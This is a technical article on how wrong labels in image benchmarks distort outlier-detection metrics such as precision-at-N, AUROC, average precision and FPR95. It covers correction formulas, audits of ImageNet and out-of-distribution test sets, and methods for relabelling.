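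Under the usual practice, N is 140. A perfect detector fills the first 50 places with the true outliers, 40 of which are labeled correctly. The other 90 places go to clean items, about one of which will be a false outlier. The expected score is about 41/140, or 0.29.

The labels are wrong, and they have also made the list too long. With N = 50, the same detector would have an expected score of 0.80 on the same labels. At N = 140, its true precision is 50/140, or 0.36, because there aren't enough outliers to fill the list.

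The next table shows which kind of labelling error distorts precision-at-N most. Each row has the same 50 true outliers among 10,000 items, with N set to the number of labelled outliers.

| Hidden-outlier rate β | False-outlier rate α | Labelled outliers | Expected P@N of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | about 140 | 0.29 |
| 0% | 1% | about 150 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.1% | about 50 | 0.80 |

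Removing nine out of ten false outliers would raise the ceiling by 0.51, while finding every hidden outlier would raise it by only 0.05. *Beyond survivorship bias* makes the similar point that mistakes on the negative items dilute a difference between shares most when the true share is small. Rechecking the labelled outliers also takes much less work, since there are 140 of them and 9,860 items labelled clean.

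Detectors can still be compared when the ceiling is low. A detector that placed only 25 of the 50 outliers in its top 140 would have an expected score of 0.15, well below the perfect detector's 0.29. But someone who saw the 0.29 without knowing the ceiling would probably conclude that the perfect detector was useless.

### Undoing the shift

If α and β are known, solving the formula for p gives an estimate of the true precision:

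estimated true P@N = (measured P@N − α) / (1 − α − β)

On the 1,000 images, a measured score of 0.47 corrects to 0.70. Estimating the rates usually requires a more careful reviewer to recheck a sample of the labels, which adds uncertainty. In the simulation by Goldberg and colleagues, the usual 95% confidence interval around the uncorrected score contained the true precision only 5% of the time. The wider, corrected interval contained it 95% of the time.

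Goldberg and colleagues then used the correction at eBay, where they had measured the precision of the top three search results twice, ten days apart. Precision had risen from 0.626 to 0.639, and a standard test gave a p-value of 0.011. An in-house expert rechecked 143 of the judgements, which put α at about 0.20 and β at about 0.27. The corrected precisions, 0.805 and 0.828, were further apart, but their standard errors were so large that the p-value became 0.841. They concluded that the apparent change was an artefact of the judges' errors.

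That conclusion is too strong for a benchmark with one set of labels. The calculation treats the errors in the two corrected scores as independent, although both scores rely on the same estimates of α and β. If the true rates were the same on both occasions, an error in estimating them would shift both scores together, and the p-value would be only about 0.02. The independence assumption is easier to defend if different judges worked on the two occasions, as may have happened at eBay, but in an outlier benchmark every detector is scored against the same labels. As long as the noise is class-conditional, uncertainty about α and β affects the absolute scores but gives no reason to doubt the detectors' order.

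The correction fails when the labels carry little information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small, and it can also return impossible values. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers had confirmed 23, a case in which the correction gives an estimate of zero or less. It also can't give a useful estimate for a detector whose measured P@N is 0.

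Goldberg and colleagues also tried the correction on two systems from TREC, a series of search-engine competitions. Experts rechecked some of the judgements and found that the original judges had recognised only 17 of 38 relevant documents for one system and 14 of 50 for the other. By the formula, the measured precisions should average at most 1 − β, or 0.45 and 0.28. They were 0.527 and 0.513, and correcting them gives impossible precisions of 1.3 and 3.7. Small samples could explain the first discrepancy but could hardly explain the second. More likely, the error rates among the rechecked documents didn't hold for the top 20 results. A measured precision well above 1 − β therefore suggests that the estimated error rates are wrong or that the errors depend on the detector's score.

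### What P@N misses when every label is right

Correct labels would remove all of these problems, but P@N would still have other weaknesses, one of which is that someone has to choose N. On a benchmark it is easy to set N to the number of labelled outliers, but Campos and colleagues point out that this assumes the user has some idea of how many outliers there are. A hospital with a new batch of scans usually doesn't. A detector's P@50 on a benchmark with 50 outliers is a poor guide to its performance on a batch of the same size that contains five.

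P@N also does not depend on the order of items within the top N. A detector with 35 outliers in its top 50 scores 0.70 whether the 15 clean images come first or last. A reviewer who stopped after 20 images would find 5 outliers in the first case and 20 in the second.

P@N also doesn't measure how far below the top N the missed outliers rank. In *Efficient Curation of Invertebrate Image Datasets Using Feature Embeddings*, Impiö, Rehsen and Raitoharju (2024) searched 90,380 photographs of insects and similar animals for faulty images. Of these, 324 showed a detached body part, such as a leg, instead of the whole animal. Ranking the photographs by how far the animal's size differed from the average for its group gave a P@N of 0.49, so about half of the 324 were in the top 324. Most of the others were just below the cutoff, and a reviewer could find 95% of the detached parts by looking at only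 the top 0.6% of the photographs, about 540.

Finally, P@N is imprecise when N is small. If the 50 items behave roughly like independent draws, the standard error of a precision of 0.70 is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) ≈ 0.065

so a 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.83. With 500 items the standard error would be 0.02. A comparison of two detectors on the same data is usually less uncertain than this suggests, because their lists overlap. Suppose two lists of 50 share 40 items. Of the ten that only detector A lists, five are outliers, and of the ten that only detector B lists, two are. A leads by 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.04, compared with 0.09 or more for two separate lists with similar scores. Even so, a lead of three images out of 50 is weak evidence that A is better.

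### Why keep it, and what to report with it

The best argument for P@N is that it often matches how people use a detector. An inspector who can examine 50 parts a day wants to know how many of those 50 will be defective, and P@50 measures that directly. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) treats the search for wrong labels in image datasets as this kind of problem, where the aim is to find as many errors as possible with as little manual review as possible. A simple baseline in that study found nearly all the errors, but at most about 2% of the items it flagged were real errors, too few for the method to be usable.

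Measures that cover the whole ranking can miss poor performance at the top of it. Impiö and colleagues tested a second collection of 163,519 photographs, of which 5.8% were faulty. Their method based on a neural network's image features had a respectable AUROC of 0.83, but its P@N was 0.063, barely above the 0.058 expected from picking photographs at random. Someone reviewing from the top of that list would have spent most of their time on photographs with nothing wrong.

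Correcting P@N also takes little relabeling. P@N depends only on the labels of N items, so rechecking the 50 images in a detector's list gives its true P@50 without estimating α or β, and without assuming that the errors are independent of the score. For the perfect detector in the 1,000-image example, rechecking would raise P@50 from 0.67 to 1.00. Comparing two detectors takes at most 100 checks, and fewer if their lists overlap.

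This argument supports setting N from the review budget. It gives much less support to setting N to the number of labelled outliers, because the length of the list then depends on the labels that are in doubt. When the budget is unknown, it is better to report precision at several list lengths, such as 25, 50, 100 and 200. A detector that leads at all four is a safer choice than one that leads only at 50. In the search for detached body parts, reporting results for a list of 540 as well as the usual 324 would have shown that most of the missing parts were just below the cutoff.

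Each score needs the base rate beside it, and also the attainable ceiling, meaning the expected score of a perfect detector on the labels as they stand. If there are K true outliers, the ceiling is 1 − β for lists of up to K items and α + (1 − α − β)K/N for longer ones. For the 1,000 images, where the base rate is 0.05 by the labels and 0.06 in truth, the ceilings are:

| List length N | Ceiling with correct labels | Ceiling with the actual labels |
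|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The last column requires estimates of α and β, which few benchmarks provide. Without them, the researcher can at least state the ceiling under a few assumed rates, such as β = 0.1 and β = 0.3. If a detector scores above the ceiling, that is a reason to look for label errors that favour it.

Dağıdır and colleagues divide each P@N score by the best one in the same comparison. When α is close to zero and the noise is class-conditional, this nearly cancels the effect of hidden outliers. The detectors with true precisions of 0.90 and 0.70 have expected measured scores of 0.60 and 0.47, and in both cases the lower score is 0.78 of the higher. But the best detector always gets 1.00, however bad it is, so the original scores should be published as well.

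## What wrong labels do to AUROC and other measures

AUROC compares every labelled outlier with every item labelled clean, so a single wrong label affects many comparisons. In the benchmark of 1,000 images with 30 wrong labels, each of the 50 labelled outliers is compared with 950 images, and ten of those 50 outliers are actually clean. The effect is easy to calculate because each of the two labels in a pair is either right or wrong, which gives only four kinds of pair.

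### Four kinds of pair

Let A be a detector's true AUROC. Its measured AUROC is the fraction of all 47,500 pairs in which the labelled outlier ranks higher than the labelled inlier.

| The labelled outlier is really | The image labelled clean is really | Number of pairs | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| an outlier | clean | 40 × 930 = 37,200 | A |
| an outlier | an outlier | 40 × 20 = 800 | ½ |
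| clean | clean | 10 × 930 = 9,300 | ½ |
| clean | an outlier | 10 × 20 = 200 | 1 − A |

When both images are really outliers, or both are really clean, neither should rank higher, and the one labelled an outlier ranks first about half the time. When both labels are wrong, the pair counts as correct only if the detector ranks the clean image above the outlier, which happens with probability 1 − A.

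Let a be the share of labelled outliers that are really clean, and b the share of items labelled clean that are really outliers. These are the error rates that an audit would find, not the α and β of the P@N formula. Weighting the four credits by how common each kind of pair is gives:

measured AUROC = (1 − a)(1 − b)A + ½(1 − a)b + ½a(1 − b) + ab(1 − A) = (1 − a − b)A + (a + b)/2

For the 1,000 images, a is 10/50, or 0.2, and b is 20/950, or 0.021. The expected measured AUROC is about 0.85 for a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95, and about 0.89 for a perfect detector.

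A detector that ranks at random still gets 0.5, so errors of this kind pull every score towards 0.5. They can't flatter a detector that is better than chance, as they sometimes do with P@N. The order of two detectors stays the same in expectation as long as a + b is below 1, but the gap between them shrinks, here by 22%. If an audit has estimated a and b, the formula can be reversed:

estimated true AUROC = ½ + (measured AUROC − ½) / (1 − a − b)

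The base rate affects expected AUROC through a, although it doesn't appear in the formula itself. In the earlier example of 10,000 items with 50 true outliers, mislabelling 1% of the clean items produced about 100 false outliers alongside 40 real ones. This makes a about 0.71, so even a perfect detector has an expected AUROC of only 0.64.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved the formula differently, starting from the balanced error, which is the mean of the share of clean items that a detector flags and the share of outliers that it misses. The balanced error follows the same kind of straight-line relation, and so does AUROC, because it can be written as an average of balanced errors over many cutoffs. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*, give the proof by kinds of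 pair. They also cover the case where the labeled outliers have been confirmed but the remaining items are unchecked. Then a is 0 and b is the share of outliers among the unchecked items, so if that share is 5%, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 0.975.

These papers are mainly about training. Menon and colleagues wanted to show that a program can maximise AUROC on noisy labels without knowing the error rates. In practice, training programs replace the count of wrongly ordered pairs with a smoother penalty, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) showed that the result doesn't hold for every replacement. It holds if the penalties for a pair in one order and in the reverse order always add up to the same constant. The plain count meets this condition, since the penalty is 0 for one order and 1 for the other. The common logistic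 penalty doesn't, so pairs of two outliers or two clean items no longer contribute a fixed amount, and training can favour a different detector. This problem doesn't affect AUROC as a test score, because AUROC uses the plain count.

### When the mislabelled items are not typical

The formula assumes that false outliers score like other clean items and hidden outliers score like other outliers. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, describe this as a mixture model, in which the items labelled as outliers are a random sample of true outliers mixed with a random sample of clean items, and the items labelled clean are a similar mixture in different proportions. Class-conditional noise is a special case of this model.

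AUROC depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the ten false outliers among the 1,000 images are the strangest-looking clean images, such as badly written 7s that a labeller mistook for something else. A perfect detector ranks them just below the real outliers, and its AUROC is 0.99. If they are instead the ten most ordinary clean images, perhaps because of a clerical mistake, its AUROC is 0.79, even though the error rates are the same.

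In the extreme case, a detector that copies every label, mistakes included, has a measured AUROC of 1.00, while the perfect detector has 0.89. If the copying detector orders the images at random within each label, its true AUROC is 0.83.

A weaker guarantee covers some errors that depend on the item. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical data, restates it for errors that become more likely near the boundary between the two classes. Under certain conditions, the ranking that maximises AUROC on the noisy labels also maximises it on the correct ones. This applies only to the best possible ranking, so noisy labels can still put two imperfect detectors in the wrong order.

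Even with typical errors, AUROC varies by chance, depending on which clean images are mislabeled. With only ten false outliers, a perfect detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.018. Two perfect detectors that order the clean images in unrelated ways would therefore typically differ by around 0.025 on the same labels. A lead of 0.02 on this benchmark is weak evidence that one detector is better, although the formula implies that the better detector is ahead on average.

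### The best attainable AUROC

Wrong labels limit the perfect detector to 0.89. A second limit applies when the data leave an item's class uncertain, as when a scan is too blurred for anyone to be sure. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) estimates this second limit from soft labels, which give each item a probability of being an outlier instead of a yes or no.

Suppose two scans have outlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. A detector does best to rank the first scan higher. That order is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, when only the first scan is an outlier, and wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, when only the second one is. Otherwise the scans belong to the same class and the pair doesn't count. Summing these probabilities over all pairs of items gives an estimate of the highest AUROC that any detector could reach.

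Real soft labels are often distorted, for instance because annotators saw a shrunken version of each image and were less certain than they should have been. Ushio and colleagues allow for some random noise and an unknown distortion that preserves the order of the probabilities. To undo the distortion, they take one yes-or-no label per item and fit the curve that best predicts those labels and never decreases as the soft label rises. In a simulation with 10,000 points, the corrected estimates were close to the true optimum, while estimates from the distorted soft labels missed it by about ten times the width of the confidence interval.

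Researchers test estimators on real data, where the optimum is unknown, by adding a known amount of label noise and checking whether the estimates stay within theoretical limits. Replacing a share ν of the labels with random labels drawn at the base rate changes the best possible AUROC from A to (1 − ν)A + ν/2. This is the four-pair formula with a + b = ν.

Ushio and colleagues state that the method doesn't cover errors that depend on the individual item in arbitrary ways. Their guarantee for distorted soft labels also weakens when one class is rare, and its margin of error is about five times as wide with 5% outliers as with equal classes. The method also needs sound yes-or-no labels. If those come from the doubtful benchmark, the result is closer to the best score attainable against the wrong labels.

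### Average precision

AP has no correction as simple as the one for AUROC. Suppose a detector ranks ten items and puts the three true outliers at ranks 1, 2 and 3, so both measures are 1. The table shows what happens when the benchmark labels one of the three as clean.

| Hidden outlier | AP | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| the one at rank 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the one at rank 2 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| the one at rank 1 | 0.58 | 0.875 |

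If the outlier at rank 3 is hidden, the labelled outliers are still at the top of the list. If the outlier at rank 1 is hidden, they are at ranks 2 and 3, where the precisions are 1/2 and 2/3, so AP falls to 0.58. Only two of the 16 pairs that AUROC counts are then in the wrong order. If each of the three outliers is equally likely to be hidden, AP averages 0.81 and AUROC averages 0.94, the value the formula gives for a = 0 and b = 1/8.

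No formula can convert a true AP into an expected measured AP in the same way, because the result also depends on where the outliers rank. Suppose 20 items include two outliers. Detector X ranks them 1 and 20, for an AP of 0.55, and detector Y ranks them 2 and 3, for an AP of 0.58. If one outlier, chosen at random, is mislabeled as an inlier, X's measured AP is either 1 or 0.05, with a mean of 0.525, and Y's is either 1/2 or 1/3, with a mean of 0.42. X now leads on average, even though the error is typical of its class. Y's mean AUROC is still far higher than X's, at 0.92 to 0.50.

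This reversal requires very few outliers. In a large benchmark whose only errors are hidden outliers, the expected AP is close to (1 − β) times its true value, where β is the hidden-outlier rate. This relation does not hold when there are false outliers, because each one adds a term to the mean, the precision at its own rank, which depends on how the detector orders the clean items.

Menon and colleagues partly explain why AUROC is special. They prove that among weighted sums of the false positive and false negative rates, only the balanced error and its multiples have a linear relation between their noisy and true values. The proof doesn't cover AP directly, but precision also depends on the proportion of outliers, which wrong labels change too.

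The measures also differ in which errors affect them most. The next table gives the expected scores of a perfect detector on the 1,000 images. In each row, N is the number of labelled outliers.

| Labels | P@N | AP | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Only the 10 false outliers corrected | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Only the 20 hidden outliers corrected | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

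Correcting the false outliers removes almost all of the error in AUROC but does not improve P@N. AUROC gives equal weight to the percentage of wrong labels in each class, and false outliers are 20% of the labelled outliers, while hidden outliers are only 2% of the images labelled clean. P@N and AP depend heavily on the labels at the top of the ranking, where a good detector puts the hidden outliers. If there is time to recheck only one kind of label, the better choice therefore depends on which measure matters.

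### False positives at a 95% true-positive rate

Papers on OOD detection often report the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, or FPR95. These papers usually count ID images, the clean items, as the positives, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector missed. To compute FPR95, the researcher sets the cutoff so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID images, then measures the share of OOD images that it also accepts. A lower FPR95 is better.

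Suppose a share c of the OOD set really consists of ID images, which makes them false outliers. If they score like other ID images, the detector accepts 95% of them, and the benchmark counts each acceptance as a mistake:

measured FPR95 = (1 − c) × true FPR95 + 0.95c

With c = 0.2, a perfect detector has a measured FPR95 of 19%, and a detector with a true rate of 10% has a measured rate of 27%. This value of c is realistic, since Guo cites an inspection that found an ID object in 20% of the images in ImageNet-O, a test set for OOD detection. Two detectors keep the same order in expectation, because c is the same for both. The formula overstates the increase in measured FPR95 if the mislabeled images are unusual for their class, since the detector would then reject more of them.

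Errors in the ID set have a less regular effect because they move the cutoff. Suppose 4% of the images in the ID set are really OOD. A perfect detector can reach the 95% target without accepting any of them, so its FPR95 is still 0. If 10% are OOD, the detector has to accept half of these hidden outliers to reach 95%. If they are typical of the OOD test set, it will also accept half of that set, so its FPR95 will be 50%, while its AUROC will fall only to 0.95. A very high FPR95 beside a good AUROC may be a sign of hidden outliers in the ID set, though a detector that really misses some outliers can produce the same pattern.

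### Whether rankings survive real label errors

The formulas describe idealised errors, but people have also found and corrected real ones. The best-known study, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged items whose labels were unlikely according to a trained model, and five crowd workers judged each item sent for checking. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated share of wrong labels averaged at least 3.3% across the test sets, and ranged from 0.15% for the MNIST digits to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

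Correcting these labels left the ranking of classifiers essentially unchanged on ImageNet and on the full CIFAR-10 test set. To simulate noisier data, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled ImageNet images at random, which raised the share of originally mislabelled ones. At the initial 2.9%, ResNet-50 was more accurate than the smaller ResNet-18. At 9%, ResNet-18 was more accurate on the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels, so anyone relying on those would have picked the worse network. On CIFAR-10, the smaller VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 after the mislabelled share rose by about five percentage points.

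This is evidence that a reversal can happen, but it comes from an altered test set and relies on the assumption that a noisier dataset would contain more of the same kind of error. A ResNet-50 network flagged the ImageNet labels and proposed the alternatives that the workers considered, so similar networks may do unusually well on the corrected images.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), a later and more thorough study of ImageNet, used trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. This time the models' order changed on the ordinary test set. EfficientNetV2 led SigLIP2-g by 87.07% to 86.74% on the old labels but trailed it by 88.23% to 88.99% on the new ones. Among the ten models compared, four of the 45 pairs swapped places. The two models in each of these pairs had been within 1.7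 percentage points of each other, and the top two and bottom three models kept their positions.

Some of this change may come from the scoring, because the new labels count a prediction as correct if it matches any of several objects in a picture. But SigLIP2-g was also slightly ahead on images that have only one valid label and whose old and new labels agree. EfficientNetV2's original lead must have come from the other images, where the old label was wrong, was one of several valid ones, or belonged to a class that ImageNet lists under two names.

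In each of the four swaps, a model trained on images paired with text gained on one trained or adapted on ImageNet's own labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which relabelled 625 of the 1,000 classes, similarly reports that the new labels almost halved the gap between the best multimodal language models and supervised ones. The label errors therefore violated the AUROC formula's condition that errors be neutral between families of models.

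Rankings on other benchmarks were mostly stable, with a few large moves. Guo measured the agreement between old and new rankings on ImageNet-Hard with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical. On a sample of the whole benchmark it was 0.90, meaning about 5% of pairs swapped order. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Like outlier detection, this task has only two labels. Rankings by precision and by recall stayed roughly the same, but some models, including two versions of InternVL2.5, fell to the bottom of a ranking.

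So rankings seem fairly reliable when the gaps between models are large and the errors affect all models alike. They are least reliable when models with similar scores have learned from different labels. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark for computer code, attributes the ResNet reversal to the networks having trained on data with the same label errors as the test set.

None of these studies tested outlier detectors. One-class detectors are the outlier detectors most exposed to errors shared between training and test labels, because they train on items labelled clean. If images with faint scratches are wrongly labelled clean in both the training and test sets, the detector may learn to treat the scratches as normal, and this will be scored as correct.

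## Checking image benchmarks for wrong labels

Auditors of an image benchmark want to know how many labels are wrong and which ones. They should first check a random sample, which gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate but contains few errors because most labels are right. They should then check a sample of suspicious images to find many errors, and keep those results separate because they would bias the estimate.

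### Estimating the error rate

The auditor samples the labelled outliers and the images labelled clean separately, because their error rates can differ widely and the AUROC formula uses both. In the benchmark of 1,000 images, reviewers can check all 50 labelled outliers and a random 200 of the 950 images labelled clean. If four of the 200 are outliers, the estimated error rate among images labelled clean is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 5%. With a sample of 400, the estimate is accurate to within five percentage points for a rate near 50%, and to within about one and a half for a rate near 2%. If reviewers find no errors in 400 images, the true rate is probably below 0.75%.

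The wording of the question also affects whether annotators notice wrong labels. ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each class, then asked workers whether each picture showed that class. A worker who expects the answer to be yes can easily accept a picture of something similar. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators instead saw several candidate labels for each image and chose one for each object. They did this for 10,000 images, ten drawn at random from each class. In a factory benchmark such as MVTec AD, where some images of defective parts are labeled "good", it is likewise better to ask "What defects do you see?" than "Is this part good?"

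### Finding the errors

Reviewers then check the images labelled clean that have the highest outlier scores and the images labelled outliers that have the lowest, because these are where detectors and labels disagree. Using several kinds of detector helps, since each makes different mistakes. No detector should be trained on the images it scores, or it may reproduce their label errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how to avoid this with cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others.

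Suppose reviewers check the 40 images labelled clean that a detector scores highest, and 15 of them are hidden outliers.

| Images labelled clean | Number | Hidden outliers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 with the highest scores | 40 | 15 | 37.5% |
| The rest | 910 | 5 | 0.5% |
| All | 950 | 20 | 2.1% |

Applying the 37.5% to all 950 images would give 356 hidden outliers instead of 20. Counting only the 15 that reviewers found would give a rate of 1.6%, which is too low because it assumes the other 910 labels are all correct. To estimate the total, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the 910. If they check 182, or one in five, they can expect to find one hidden outlier. Each one found in the sample represents five among the 910, so the estimated total is 15 + 5 = 20. This estimate is rough, since finding none would have given 15 and finding two would have given 25.

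Audits show that the share of errors among suspicious labels is a poor estimate of the share in the whole dataset. Northcutt and colleagues had workers check 100 suspicious labels in the MNIST test set and 307 in AudioSet, a collection of sound clips. The workers rejected 15% of the MNIST labels they checked and 90% of the AudioSet labels. These errors made up 0.15% and 1.35% of the whole test sets.

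On ImageNet, the same study shows how many errors a search of suspicious items can miss. The algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images, and workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 6% of the set. Experts then reviewed about one flagged and one unflagged image from each class and found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Most of the errors were in the unflagged images because there were far more of them, and the estimate for the whole set rose from 6% to nearly 20%.

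The higher figure depends on a broad definition of an error. In more than half of the unflagged "errors", the original label was right but a second label also applied. If an error means a label for something absent from the picture, the experts' figures imply a rate of about 9%. That is closer to the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found when they relabelled the whole set.

### Hiding the score from reviewers

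Reviewers should not see a detector's score or know which sample an image came from. Someone who knows that a detector flagged an image will look harder for a flaw, and may settle a doubtful case in the detector's favour. The corrected benchmark would then overstate that detector's performance. The simplest protection is to shuffle both samples into one queue and record the source of each image in a separate file.

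Northcutt and colleagues showed workers the original label and the model's suggestion as options (a) and (b) in random order, so the workers couldn't tell which was which. This was a partial precaution, because the workers saw only flagged images, and anyone who guessed this had a reason to expect errors.

Giving some images to more than one reviewer is also useful, whatever rule later combines their votes. Volkov and colleagues occasionally did this without telling their annotators, to check their consistency. The annotators sometimes found out when they discussed difficult images with each other. The comparisons also exposed cases that the written instructions didn't cover.

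### False outliers in out-of-distribution test sets

In the best-known audit of OOD benchmarks, *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They looked for objects from any of those classes, since an image counts as OOD only if it shows none, even in the background. Images that fail this test are false outliers. They call these "ID contamination", although "contamination" usually means outliers mixed in with inliers.

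Several of the test sets draw on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,800 classes.

| Test set | Contents | Images with an ID object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes of 50 kinds | 59.5% |
| Species | animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy part | classes chosen by their distance from ImageNet's in a word hierarchy | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard part | as above, but closer classes | 41.6% |
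| COOD | filtered ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% |
| IN-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 360 classes dropped from an earlier ImageNet | 26.9% |
| Textures | surfaces with 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that a classifier misread with confidence | 20.2% |
| Textures43 | Textures without four overlapping patterns | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | images that human labellers judged to be OOD | 4.9% |
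| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With 400 images per set, the sampling error is about five points for Places and less than two for the plants. Bitterwolf and colleagues left out unclear images, whose share was highest in Places, at 6.7%. Counting all of those as OOD would lower the mislabelled share of Places to about 56%, and counting them all as ID would raise it to about 62%, so over half the set is mislabelled either way.

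The false outliers have two causes. The first is categorical overlap, where a whole class in the OOD set matches an ImageNet class or falls within it. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" while ImageNet has "hay", and the fungi in Species largely coincide with ImageNet's "mushroom". The second is incidental overlap, where the class is acceptable but a particular picture also shows an ImageNet object, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a plate in a picture of a table knife.

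A benchmark's makers can find categorical overlaps by comparing lists of classes, but this can be hard because overlapping classes may have different names. ImageNet-21K, for example, has a separate class called "police dog", which mostly shows German shepherds, an ImageNet class. Incidental overlaps are visible only in the pictures. Other researchers had already removed four overlapping classes from Textures, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but this only lowered the share of false outliers from 25.6% to 20.0%. Many of the remaining striped textures, for instance, are zebra stripes.

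### Why good detectors lose points

Many OOD detectors start from a classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class. If the confidence is above a cutoff, the detector accepts the image as ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues used this method to compare a strong Vision Transformer with the weaker ResNet-50. For both, a cutoff of 38% confidence accepted 95% of ID images.

One test picture shows a flying fox with some oranges in the background. ImageNet has a class for oranges but not for flying foxes. The Vision Transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image. ResNet-50 wrongly guessed "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was so low that it rejected the image. Because the benchmark labels the picture OOD, it counts the Vision Transformer's correct answer as a false positive and ResNet-50's rejection as a success.

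Removing the false outliers lowered false-positive rates. With the Vision Transformer, FPR95 on Species fell by 25.6 points for the confidence method and by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the nearest class. On Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis detector improved more on both sets, so the false outliers had also distorted the gap between the methods. For one strong detector on Species, over 85% of the supposed false positives contained an ID object.

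*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared the full and cleaned versions of eleven of these test sets, using 21 detection methods with a newer classifier, EVA02-L. With the best method for each set, cleaning lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. The rate fell from 40.2% to 15.1% on Species, but only from 1.2% to 0.5% on the plants, which had few errors to remove. Some cleaned samples have only about 150 images, and picking the best of 21 methods on so few makes the cleaned scores look slightly too good.

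The results for Species also show that detectors don't yet recognise all the ID objects. If EVA02-L accepted 95% of the false outliers, as it does with ordinary ID images, its FPR95 on the full set would be about 61%. The measured 40.2% implies that it accepted only about 60% of the false outliers. For Places, the same calculation gives an acceptance rate of about 35%. Many of the missed objects are probably small, half hidden or unusual for their class. As classifiers improve, they will recognise more of these objects, so their scores on the uncleaned sets may get worse. A detector that accepted 95% of the ID images in Species and rejected every true outlier would have an FPR95 of about 54%, well above EVA02-L's.

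### How the NINCO images were checked

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a new test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They chose the classes first, using dictionary definitions, Wikipedia and biological classifications to reject any that overlapped with ImageNet. They excluded doubtful classes too. For example, ImageNet's "orangutan" label includes the scientific name of only the Bornean species, but a photograph of a Sumatran orangutan still fits the everyday word, so they didn't count Sumatran orangutans as OOD.

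They then inspected every image in the remaining classes themselves instead of hiring workers. Because nobody can keep all 1,000 ImageNet classes in mind, their screen showed a Vision Transformer's five most likely classes beside each image. They removed an image if an ID object was even partly visible, if they couldn't tell whether one was, or if the OOD object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. They did not verify the species of most animals and plants, because experts had already curated those labels on the website iNaturalist.

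Some rankings on NINCO differ from those on the older test sets. For one Vision Transformer, the best method changed from ViM to Mahalanobis distance, and a variant of Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. NINCO also contains different classes, so these changes can't be attributed to label errors alone. Comparing full and cleaned versions of the same test set gives better evidence of the effect of label errors, and it shows large changes in the scores and in the gaps between methods.

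### Hidden outliers in ImageNet itself

The ID side of the benchmark has errors too. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet validation set and named the result ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators worked through the images in groups of related classes. Before labelling a group, they looked at its pictures and wrote down what each class contained, because the class names were often misleading. The class "tiger cat", for example, includes tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

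The annotators first tried to label every visible object, but the result depended on how far each person zoomed in, so the instructions changed and they labelled only what stood out when they first saw the picture. They could mark an image "none" if they found no ImageNet object, and were to choose "not sure" if they had any doubt. In the published results, 1,886 images (3.8%) show no ImageNet class.

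Rozumnyi and colleagues used such images to build an OOD test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k. They started with 2,597 images that ReImageNet had left without a class, more than the 1,886 above, perhaps because ReImageNet's final round of checks was still under way. For each image, the annotators had five kinds of evidence:

- a description written by the language model GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search, which can lead to the original photograph and its caption
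- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model, which compares pictures with text, ranked closest to the image
- the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often confused with the original label.

Two annotators first judged each image independently as OOD, ID or ambiguous. To call an image OOD, an annotator had to name the object and find no ImageNet object anywhere in the picture. Verdicts on which both agreed became final. A third annotator then joined them to review the disputed images, and any image on which the three couldn't all agree became ambiguous.

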